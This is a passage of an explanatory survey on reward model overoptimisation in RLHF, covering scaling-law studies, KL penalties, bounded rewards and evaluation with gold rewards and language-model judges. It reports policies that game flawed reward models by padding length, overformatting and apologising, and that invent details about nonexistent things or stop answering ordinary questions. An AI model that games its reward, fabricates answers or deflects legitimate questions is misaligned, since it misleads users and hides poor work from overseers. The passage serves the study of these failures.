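The formula describes the policy that training reaches if it succeeds completely, but real training gets there by trial and error. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to the prompt above, each with a 10% chance of being B. At least one of the eight is B 57% of the time. If exactly one is, the average score is about 1.06, so B scores 0.44 above average and each A scores 0.06 below. GRPO would then raise the probability of B and lower that of A. This makes the next group more likely to contain a B, and the process repeats.

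Subtracting the group's average reward removes any bonus that all eight responses share. Once every response has bullet points, a fixed bonus for bullet points no longer changes the policy. But responses nearly always differ in length, so a reward for length can keep making them longer until something else stops it.

Best-of-n sampling also finds B, returning it whenever at least one of the n samples is a B, which happens 34% of the time with four samples and 81% with sixteen. But it can only choose among responses the reference policy already produces. Reinforcement learning samples from a policy that it updates at each step, so it can reach responses the reference policy would almost never produce.

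Policy training often produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* says that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of responses that were rare in the training data, where superficial features dominate the score. Lamparth and colleagues describe a gap between the responses developers use to check a reward model and the responses the policy writes and is rewarded for. A small error on the first set can become a large one on the second, because the policy moves towards whatever the reward model overrates.

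### The 2022 overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard demonstration of overoptimisation. It measures how true quality changes as optimisation pressure increases. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's reward model as the gold reward, their measure of true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

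They measured drift as d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref). For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000. With the average gold reward of the initial policy set to zero, two formulas fit the results:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. The first term gives the early gains, which rise in proportion to d. The second grows faster and eventually outweighs it. For best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. (The second formula probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite.)

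Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still fit. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Several of their other results bear on overfitting:

- **Size of the reward model.** Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for all sizes and b fell steadily as the proxy grew.
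- **Amount of data.** Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more data gave better gold scores.
- **Repeated data.** Four epochs instead of one made no difference to the gold score, but four times as much data improved it substantially.
- **Size of the policy.** A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

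Random error in the scores is not enough to explain why gold reward falls instead of just rising more slowly than the proxy. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy then raises gold reward half as fast as the proxy, on average, but gold reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better learns to reward length without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. This is a plausible reading of b, but they did not test it by examining which features the policies exploited.

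The experiment also can't detect artifacts that the proxy learns from the gold reward model. If the gold model gives long answers higher scores, the proxy learns that preference from its labels, and the extra length is then measured as quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The curves therefore show how much a policy can exploit the difference between two reward models, which may be less than it can exploit the difference between a reward model and a person.

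### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues, 2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, which fit the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The formula fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. So overoptimisation doesn't require an explicit reward model or sampling during training. Adding a length correction to the objective changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not reduce overoptimisation, and might have made it worse.

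The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses admissible. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

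σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Beyond a KL of roughly log(pM), the comparisons contain too little information to justify moving the policy further. The limit rises slowly with data. If p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises it from about 4.2σ to 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on the amount of data, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached. With the smallest proxies and noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so for these proxies the evidence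 for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. For the larger proxies trained on noiseless labels, √log M fit significantly better than log M. Re-weighting the sampled responses by exp(r/β), which approximates the optimal policy directly, gave similar results.

They did not train any policies, so they have not yet tested the revised rule under the drift that reinforcement learning produces. Their theory also gives each response the same true reward under every prompt that admits it, so it can't represent a preference that is right for one prompt and wrong for another. Their experiments, however, used real prompts.

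### Limits on the pressure

The KL penalty is the standard restraint on the policy. In the formula for the optimal policy, a larger β reduces the effect of every reward gap, whether the gap reflects quality or an error in the reward model. The penalty therefore can't stop the policy from exploiting an error without also slowing real improvement. Gao and colleagues saw this in their PPO runs, where gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy was the same whatever the penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

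Early stopping limits the damage if the developer knows when to stop. The developer can't tell this from the proxy reward, which keeps rising, and so needs a separate judge, such as people or a stronger model, to check the policy during training.

A third approach is to bound the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a study first released in 2025, replace the raw score with

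σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)),

where σ is again the logistic function and y_ref is a reference response to the same prompt. The new reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. It rises quickly at first and then levels off below 1.

If A is the reference response in the earlier example, A's reward becomes 0.5 and B's becomes 0.62. At β = 0.1, the optimal share of B then falls from 94% to 27%. Much of that fall comes from the smaller reward gap, and a larger β would have had the same effect. The bound matters when errors are large, because B's advantage over A can't exceed 0.5 however high the reward model scores B. But B still ranks above A, so the policy moves in the wrong direction.

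Fu and colleagues tested the method by training a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a reward model with about 70% accuracy. They report how often the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the trained policy's answers better than those of the policy before PPO. This figure is a length-controlled win rate, meaning it is statistically corrected for answer length.

| Reward | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
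|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Bounded score | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The policy trained on the raw score improved greatly and then collapsed, while the one trained on the bounded score stayed good through a second epoch. But the best checkpoints from the two runs were about equal, so, as Fu and colleagues say, bounding the reward gave the developer more time to stop without producing a better policy. They saw no collapse when they used GRPO instead of PPO, even with unbounded scores, and suggest that this is because GRPO has no network estimating expected scores.

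### Evidence from a larger training run

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problems in training Nvidia's reasoning models, which have 8 and 14 billion parameters. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made policy training unstable or caused it to collapse, because the scores were inaccurate or misleading. The team therefore trained the policy on prompts from the reward model's preference data, leaving out those about mathematics and competitive programming. In early experiments, including the mathematics prompts had lowered scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 2%. The paper gives no figures for the instability, so we don't know how different a prompt must be to cause it. Using familiar prompts is only a partial safeguard, because the policy still writes new responses to them, and a preference that ignores the prompt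 affects the scores of those responses too.

The size of the reward model mattered too. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy raised its reward by writing longer responses when trained against the smallest reward model, but response length was much more stable with the largest.

Training against the smallest reward model also needed more measures to delay collapse. With a small KL penalty, the best checkpoint before collapse came at step 350. Giving each response equal weight in the loss, regardless of its length, moved that checkpoint to step 550, and adding a bounded reward moved it to step 950. All three runs had the KL penalty, so the comparison does not show what the penalty contributed.

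The bounded reward let training run for longer, and the score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 46.6 to 48.7 and then to 50.8. With a correction meant to separate substance from style, the score rose from 43.1 to 46.6 and then fell to 45.8, so the last gain may have been mostly style. The differences are small and come from single runs, so this evidence is only suggestive.

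With the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different 8-billion-parameter policy, training was stable without a KL penalty or bounded reward. The policy scored 91.0 on ArenaHard without them and 90.0 with them. Wang and colleagues recommend using them only when training shows signs of instability.

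## How do policies trained on flawed reward models behave?

The best-documented effect of a flawed reward model is longer answers. The smallest reward model in the Nemotron-Cascade experiments led its policy to write longer responses, and researchers had seen the same pattern in much earlier systems. Length is also simple enough to use as the entire reward, which lets researchers see what a policy learns when its reward ignores the prompt.

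### Training on length alone

In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to questions, Stack contains preferences based on upvotes for technical answers, and RLCD contains synthetic preferences between assistant replies. The longer response was preferred only somewhat more often than the shorter one, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length among responses to the same prompt (0.55 to 0.72). PPO then made the answers longer on all three datasets.

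Comparing responses of similar length from before and after training shows how much of the reward gain came from length. Improvement among responses of similar length accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from writing longer responses.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula:

R = 1 − |length/N − 1|.

The target length, N, is between 120 and 200 tokens, depending on the dataset. A response of exactly N tokens scores 1, and one twice as long scores 0. The KL penalty stayed in place. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared the resulting policies.

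| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs won by the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Mean tokens before and after ordinary PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Ordinary PPO's win rate over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length-only PPO's win rate over the starting model | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length-only PPO's win rate over ordinary PPO | 48% | 43% | 48% |

Training on a reward with no information about the prompt reproduced most of the gains of ordinary training, though on Stack the resulting policy clearly lost in a direct comparison with the ordinarily trained one. The gains may have come from the simulated annotators favoring long answers. But Singhal and colleagues note that answers of the right length were often more informative, so some of the gain may be real.

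Training on length alone also changed something besides length. The researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons with the starting model's ordinary answers. The length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the same comparisons.

A year later, Kim and Seo (2024) got what looks like the opposite result in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*. They also trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO, but their proxy reward was the number of words divided by 100, with no target length. The gold reward, which came from a public 34-billion-parameter reward model, rose for the first 1,000 steps and then fell for the rest of training, while the proxy reward kept rising.

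The policy made its responses longer by repeating itself and going off topic. On the first of two datasets, responses grew from 126 to 351 tokens, and a measure of repeated four-word sequences rose from 0.05 to 0.32. The share of sentences that GPT-4 judged relevant to the prompt fell from 86% to 77% on the first dataset and from 88% to 65% on the second.

The two studies are compatible. Singhal and colleagues trained for at most 400 steps, as Kim and Seo point out, and in Kim and Seo's own runs the gold reward was still higher after 1,000 steps than at the start. A step is not exactly the same amount of training in both studies. Singhal and colleagues' reward also stopped favouring extra length once a response reached the target length. The studies measured quality differently, too. Kim and Seo's length-only policy still won 67.5% of GPT-4's comparisons with its starting model on Vicuna-Bench,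 a set of chat questions, despite the large fall in its gold reward. If they had reported only that win rate, their result would have looked much like the earlier one.

Kim and Seo also tried multiplying the length reward by the share of three-word sequences that were not repeats. This formula still doesn't use the prompt. On the second dataset, it produced a policy with a 41.6% win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat instructions judged by GPT-4. Training directly on the gold reward model gave 44.0%, and the starting model had 23.2%. On the first dataset, training on the formula gave a much lower win rate than training on the gold reward model (20.3% against 29.1%), so the close result may be specific to the second dataset.

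The policy trained on the two-part formula did much worse than the starting model on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with reference answers. Its score for overlap with the references was 13.1, compared with 34.9 for the starting model. Many of these tasks need a short, specific answer. Kim and Seo then rewarded length and relevance to the prompt only on open-ended prompts, and rewarded similarity to a reference answer on the rest. The resulting policy kept the score of 34.9 and still had a 37.2% win rate on AlpacaEval. When prompts were assigned to the two groups at random, the score fell to 28.4, so rewarding length did harm mainly on prompts that didn't call for a long answer.

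### How much of the gain is real

A trained reward model rewards artifacts as well as quality, so a policy can improve and exploit the reward model at the same time. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much of each occurs. In economics, a firm seeks rent when it profits from a regulator's rules without producing anything of value. Here, "rent" means proxy reward that is not matched by gold reward.

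The researchers built policies and reward models from two small open models, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The gold reward was the average score of two public 8-billion-parameter reward models, which also determined the preferred response in every training pair. The Qwen reward model learned faster than the Llama one, so the researchers trained Qwen on 3,000 pairs and Llama on 20,000 to make them equally accurate. Each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly.

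They trained each policy against each reward model for 600 steps with RLOO and a small KL penalty (β = 0.005), and ran each of the four combinations three times. They put all scores on a common scale, on which one unit is a standard deviation of the scores given to the starting policies' responses. They could then define

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward).

If the proxy reward rises by 2.0 and the gold reward by 1.2, the capture index is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4, so 40% of the proxy's increase is not matched by the gold reward. The index is 0 when the gold reward rises as much as the proxy, 1 when the gold reward does not change, and above 1 when it falls.

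At the end of training on the Qwen reward model, the index was 0.41 for the Qwen policy and 0.61 for the Llama policy. With the Llama reward model, it was 0.43 and 0.66, respectively. By this measure, between 34% and 59% of the proxy gain was real. Language-model judges from a separate family preferred the final answers of the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward model to the starting policy's answers 67% of the time.

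These figures are averages over the whole of training, so they don't show how the gains changed over time. In one run, the index was 0.07 at step 50, so almost all of the early gain was real. The gold reward peaked at step 370 and stayed flat. By step 600 the index had reached 0.39, because nearly all of the proxy gain after the plateau came without any gain in gold reward.

Gold reward levelled off in these runs rather than collapsing, and across the four combinations it ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty, but their evidence is thin. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty (β = 0.001), gold reward fell by 0.067 after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties (β = 0.01 and 0.05). But that 0.067 drop is within the range of the main runs, and they ran each stronger penalty only once. Longer training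 might also have turned the plateau into a decline.

The choice of policy affected the index more than the choice of reward model did. Wang and colleagues think this is because the Llama policy started out weaker, which left less real quality for training to bring out. They also tested whether a policy can more easily exploit a reward model built from the same base model. Such a reward model scored the policy's responses about 0.1 standard deviations too high from the start, but the policy gained no extra advantage from training on it.

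More preference data helped considerably. In a separate test that used best-of-64 sampling without training a policy, the average index fell from 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 preference pairs to 0.25 for those trained on 20,000 and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

### Inventing answers or avoiding them

The two reward models have nearly the same capture index, but the policies trained on them behaved very differently. Wang and colleagues tested the policies on two sets of 300 questions. The first set asked about studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that do not exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". In an honest response, the policy says that it cannot verify the item. The second set had factual questions with known answers. A 31-billion-parameter language model labelled the responses.

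| Policy | Reward model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting policy) | 83% | 41% | 10% |
| Llama | None (starting policy) | 95% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 35% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 21% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 2% | 98% |

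Policies trained on the Qwen reward model answered nearly everything and almost always made up details when asked about things that don't exist. The starting policies already did this in most cases. The Llama reward model changed its policies much more. They made up far less, but they also stopped answering ordinary questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Their low rate of invention is therefore a poor sign of honesty, since a policy that avoids answering questions will rarely make anything up.

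The policies answered correctly less often in all four combinations, although the gold reward had risen on ordinary prompts. The training prompts came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions, few of which are about nonexistent things. The policies carried over behavior they had learned on other kinds of prompts.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference by which responses each reward model scores higher. Neither reward model could check facts. On the starting policies' responses, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, while the gold reward scored them 0.80 to 1.12 below. On the Qwen policy's responses, the Llama reward model scored the two about equally before the policy's training, and scored inventions about half a standard deviation below honest responses afterward. According to Wang and colleagues, the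 Llama reward model gives higher scores to displays of diligence, such as lists of places to look.

This account fits three of the four combinations well. The exception is the Llama policy trained with the Llama reward model. On the starting policy's responses, that reward model also scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, by 0.56 standard deviations, yet training reduced how often the policy invented details from 95% of cases to 30%. The policy probably learned to deflect politely, which scored higher than both. If so, a developer who compared only invented details with honest uncertainty before training would have predicted the wrong change.

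Equally accurate reward models can produce such differences because accuracy measures only how many pairs a model ranks correctly. But the experiment doesn't establish that Qwen-based reward models in general encourage invention, because it used only one reward model of each kind for policy training, and the two differed in their amount of training data as well as their base model. The three runs per combination repeated only the policy training, so they don't show how much another Qwen reward model would have differed.

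### Faults that a reward model fails to punish

A reward model can be wrong about a behaviour either by scoring it too high relative to the alternatives or by scoring it the same as them when it should score it lower. In the second case, the reward gap is zero, so the reward creates no pressure to make the behaviour more or less common. The policy then keeps whatever fault the reference policy had.

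Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, followed this pattern. Wang and colleagues repeated their factual questions with a user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer added. Responses that adopted the suggestion received about the same proxy reward as those that didn't, with differences between −0.21 and +0.18 standard deviations. Their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower, so the proxy reward overvalued sycophantic responses.

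Even so, the policies did not become more sycophantic. Before training, suggesting a wrong answer raised the share of wrong choices by 57 percentage points for the Qwen policy and 64 for the Llama policy, counting only responses that chose either the right answer or the suggested wrong one. After training, the increases were between 49 and 67 points. The Llama policy trained on the Llama reward model provides little evidence here, because it committed to an answer so rarely that the confidence interval for its increase is more than 50 points wide.

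Wang and colleagues' explanation looks better than one based on the training prompts. The prompts rarely contained false suggestions, so policy training had little opportunity to reward or punish sycophancy directly. But they rarely included questions about nonexistent things either, and the rate of invention still changed a great deal. A more direct test would be to train on a reward model that favours agreement. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy to grow in that case but did not try it.

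The amount of training also affects the two kinds of fault differently. Stopping early limits a behaviour that the reward model scores highly, but it doesn't reduce sycophancy that was already in the reference policy. Training longer on the same reward model won't remove that sycophancy either.

### Formatting and length under a trained reward model

To find out which surface features the proxy reward model overvalued, Wang and colleagues first looked for pairs of responses with nearly equal gold reward but very different proxy reward. They then used a language model to describe how the responses in each pair differed. The responses with higher proxy reward tended to have more structured formatting, bullet points, concluding summaries, lists of external resources and disclaimers. Self-praise was rare, and none of the responses addressed the grader.

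The researchers then wrote eight rules, each of which removed one behaviour from a response and left the rest unchanged. They rescored the response after each change. If removing bold type and bullets lowers the proxy reward by 0.3 and the gold reward by 0.1, formatting accounted for 0.2 of that response's rent. Averaging this amount across responses and dividing by the total rent gained in training gives formatting's share.

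For the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward model, formatting carried 35% of the rent. For the Llama policy trained on the same reward model it carried 8%. Under the Llama reward model its share was at most 4%, and lists of resources carried about 5% instead. All eight rules together explained between 6% and 30%. (The shares of single behaviours overlap and do not add up. Concluding summaries mostly had a negative share, because the gold reward valued them more than the proxy did.)

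The Qwen policy learned to exploit formatting during reinforcement learning. With the Qwen reward model, formatting's share was negative at step 100 and reached 35% only at step 600. Best-of-n selection from the starting policy showed no formatting rent, so a developer who tested this reward model only with best-of-n would have missed the artifact that the policy later exploited most.

The rules hardly change a response's length, so the researchers estimated the effect of length on rent separately. At the same step, the three runs of a combination produced responses of different lengths to the same prompt. The researchers measured how rent varied with those differences, then multiplied the result by how much responses lengthened over training, from an initial average of about 220 tokens.

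| Policy | Reward model | Mean tokens at the end | Share of rent associated with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 420 | 22% |
| Llama | Qwen | 308 | 14% |
| Qwen | Llama | 847 | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 553 | 22% |

These shares are correlational and overlap with those for formatting, since a response with more bullet points is often longer. Wang and colleagues put the combined share at no more than half. The rest must come from less visible features, and invented details and displays of diligence are the obvious candidates. But the researchers measured those habits on specially chosen questions, so they can't say how much the habits contributed to the total on ordinary prompts.

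The growth in length is surprising because the shorter response won 55.6% of the training pairs. The proxy and gold rewards also varied with length in nearly the same way on the starting policies' responses. The excess reward for length appeared only on responses the policies wrote during training, which is an example of the gap that Lamparth and colleagues describe.

The gold reward rose slightly with length among the Qwen policies' responses but fell with length among the Llama policies' responses. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the Qwen policies used the extra length to elaborate, while the Llama policies padded.

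Larger models show a similar growth in formatting. Wang and colleagues examined successive public versions of Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The share of responses with structured formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points when developers trained these models on preferences with DPO. It then stayed flat in the last stage, which used a program rather than a reward model to check answers. We can't tell from formatting alone whether the answers got worse.

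The main experiments used models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, which have learned few facts and may invent answers or deflect questions more readily than larger models. The choice of gold reward is a more basic limitation. Two separate language-model judges agreed with it on 85% to 86% of pairs, which is good but far from perfect. The gold reward also produced the preference labels, as in the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, so the capture index counts any artifact that the proxies learned from it as real improvement. The true share of rent could therefore be higher than 41% to 66%.

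### A case that ended in collapse

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy could add an apology to almost any response, not just those that corrected a mistake or turned down a request, and it kept exploiting this pattern until training collapsed.

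Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single case, and do not report how large the preference was, how often the policy apologised or how strong a KL penalty they used in that run. The case shows that such a collapse can happen, but not how common it is or why Wang and colleagues' policies levelled off instead.

This kind of exploitation may be detectable in the policy's internal activations. In a separate check, Huang and colleagues sorted responses by hand into ones that exploited the reward model and ordinary ones, then compared a language model's activations as it processed them. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting responses, 0.75 among ordinary ones, and 0.45 between the two groups. Some of this difference could reflect shared wording, since responses that exploit the same pattern tend to look alike.

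### A habit that spread to other prompts

The policies in the cases so far exploited rewards that applied to every training prompt, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that began with a reward that applied to only some. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors.

"Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This reward was meant to encourage playful language, and creature metaphors were an easy way to sound playful.

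OpenAI had applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common under that prompt during training, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. The formula for the optimal policy does not predict this, because in the formula a bonus on one set of prompts leaves the best policy for the others unchanged. A real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a phrase more likely in one context can make it more likely in others, even if the reward applies only in the first.

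The habit of using creature words could also spread through reused text. OpenAI used responses from reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning, and found many with creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become more common. Because responses were reused, it is hard to tell how much of the spread came from shared weights and how much from the reused text, though creature words also increased during training in responses without the Nerdy prompt, which points to shared weights.

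OpenAI does not say how it built the reward or whether the metaphors made answers less useful, and an occasional mention of a goblin does little harm. But the habit appeared in one of the most widely used AI systems and grew over several model releases before OpenAI traced it to a reward. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 used the words even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to suppress them.

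## How is the resulting policy evaluated?

How well an induced policy is rated depends on how researchers obtained it and which judge they used. For example, GPT-4 preferred Kim and Seo's length-only policy to its starting model, even though the policy's gold reward had fallen far below its peak.

### Best-of-n, DPO and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n is usually the test that needs the least compute, because the responses come from the reference policy and researchers can sample them once and reuse them for every reward model they compare. In their study of rent-seeking, Wang and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and could then calculate the expected result for any n up to 256 without sampling more. A very large n still takes a lot of compute. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used n = 1,280 to compare ten reward models on 2,733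 prompts, which took almost 35 million samples.

Reinforcement learning needs new responses for each reward model, because the scores change what the policy writes next. One run by Wang and colleagues produced 307,200 responses (eight for each of 64 prompts, at each of 600 steps), and every step also updated the policy's weights. Using a reward model that splits text into tokens differently from the policy is also complicated to implement, so Malik and colleagues ran PPO only with reward models that shared their policy's tokenizer.

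Liu and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter model generate five responses to each prompt, used the reward model to compare all ten pairs, and trained the policy with DPO on the best and worst responses. They chose DPO because it made the evaluation more stable. The reward model did all its scoring before training began, so it never scored the trained policy's responses.

The table compares the three methods. Distance is the KL divergence from the reference policy, calculated with natural logarithms.

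| Method | Cost of testing another reward model | Distance from the reference policy | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Scoring existing responses | At most 1.2 for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 4.5 for n = 256 | Errors on responses the reference policy rarely writes |
| DPO on one batch of pairs | Scoring the batch, then one training run | Depends on β and the length of training | Errors on responses that only the trained policy writes |
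| Reinforcement learning | A full training run, with new responses to score at every step | No fixed limit (up to 64 in Wang and colleagues' runs) | Behaviour under other training settings |

Best-of-n would need more than 10²⁸ samples per prompt to reach a KL divergence of 64 nats from the initial policy. KL is only a rough measure of how strongly a method optimizes against the reward model, since Gao and colleagues found that the curves of reward against KL have different shapes for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. But the gap between the KL divergences the two methods reach is large enough that a reward model can pass a best-of-n test and still fail in reinforcement learning.

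In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on pairs that several annotators had judged. One Bradley-Terry model learned from the share of annotators who preferred each response, and another learned only from the majority's choice. A third model, a Gaussian one, predicted a mean and a variance for each reward. All three did about equally well under best-of-n. Under PPO, the policies trained on the majority-choice and Gaussian models quickly got worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The policies had only 1 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

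Many papers that report the "downstream" performance of reward models never run reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues used best-of-n, with n = 8 or 64, and DPO to produce the policies they describe as induced by their reward models. Wen and colleagues used only best-of-32 when they extended their study to public reward models. Such results are informative about mild optimisation, but applying them to full RLHF is an extrapolation. They are most directly useful to a developer who plans to deploy best-of-n itself. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the 2026 survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, best-of-n can be added to almost any model, including one already trained with PPO or DPO, but picking the top-scoring response can worsen reward hacking if the reward model is flawed.

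Results from reinforcement learning also depend on when training stops. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint they found across several training settings. This shows how good a policy trained with that reward model can be, but it can hide a later collapse. For example, the policy that Fu and colleagues trained on raw scores did well at its best checkpoint but had collapsed by the end of the epoch. A developer can use the good checkpoint only if they have a judge reliable enough to identify it.

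### Gold reward models as judges

A policy that exploits a bias in the reward model will appear to improve if the judge shares that bias. The main risk with a gold reward model is that it was trained on the same data as the reward models it is used to evaluate.

Wen and colleagues' experiment is an example. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter base on about 105,000 pairs, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model then served as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. This is a good way to study random errors in labels. But if all ten had learned from the shared data to favour bullet points, none of them could have exposed that bias in the others. (Wen and colleagues did balance the lengths of preferred and rejected responses, which should have reduced one such bias.)

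Studies in 2026 still used gold reward models, but more independent ones. Fang and colleagues used a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters that was trained on a different dataset from their proxies. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold reward models, which were built on different base models and agreed on 91.4% of a set of test pairs. But both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so some of their agreement may come from a shared training recipe.

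A gold reward is also no longer an independent measure once it is used in training. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, 2% of responses received the gold reward instead of the proxy reward, minus a large penalty if the proxy had greatly overrated them. The capture index, the share of the proxy gain that gold reward doesn't match, fell from 0.41 to 0.20. But the intervention barely changed how often model judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to the starting policy's, which was 67.2% of the time with it and 66.6% without it. Wang and colleagues had anticipated this problem and used the win rate from the model judges as their main measure for these runs.

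### Language models as judges

AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as a judge to compare the policy's answer to an instruction with an answer from GPT-4. The judge tends to favour longer answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. This rate comes from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from the policy being tested and the difference in length between the answers. It is the win rate that the regression predicts for answers of equal length.

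In simplified form, the regression is

P(policy wins) = σ(a + b · ℓ),

where a is the policy's advantage apart from length, ℓ is how much longer its answer is, and b is the effect of length on the judge. Suppose a = −0.2 and b · ℓ = 0.6 on every prompt. The raw win rate is σ(0.4), or 60%. Setting ℓ to zero gives σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the policy appeared to win only because it wrote more. The correction can be this large in practice: it lowered the win rate of one of Liu and colleagues' policies by 17 percentage points.

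The correction removes only the effect of length, so a judge that favours bullet points or confident detail will still reward them. The regression can also penalise an answer whose extra length comes from useful information because, like a reward model, it does not reliably separate length from quality.

MT-Bench uses a language model to score answers to 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and does not correct for the length of the answers. Liu and colleagues used it to evaluate their DPO policies, but not best-of-n, because it involves a second turn.

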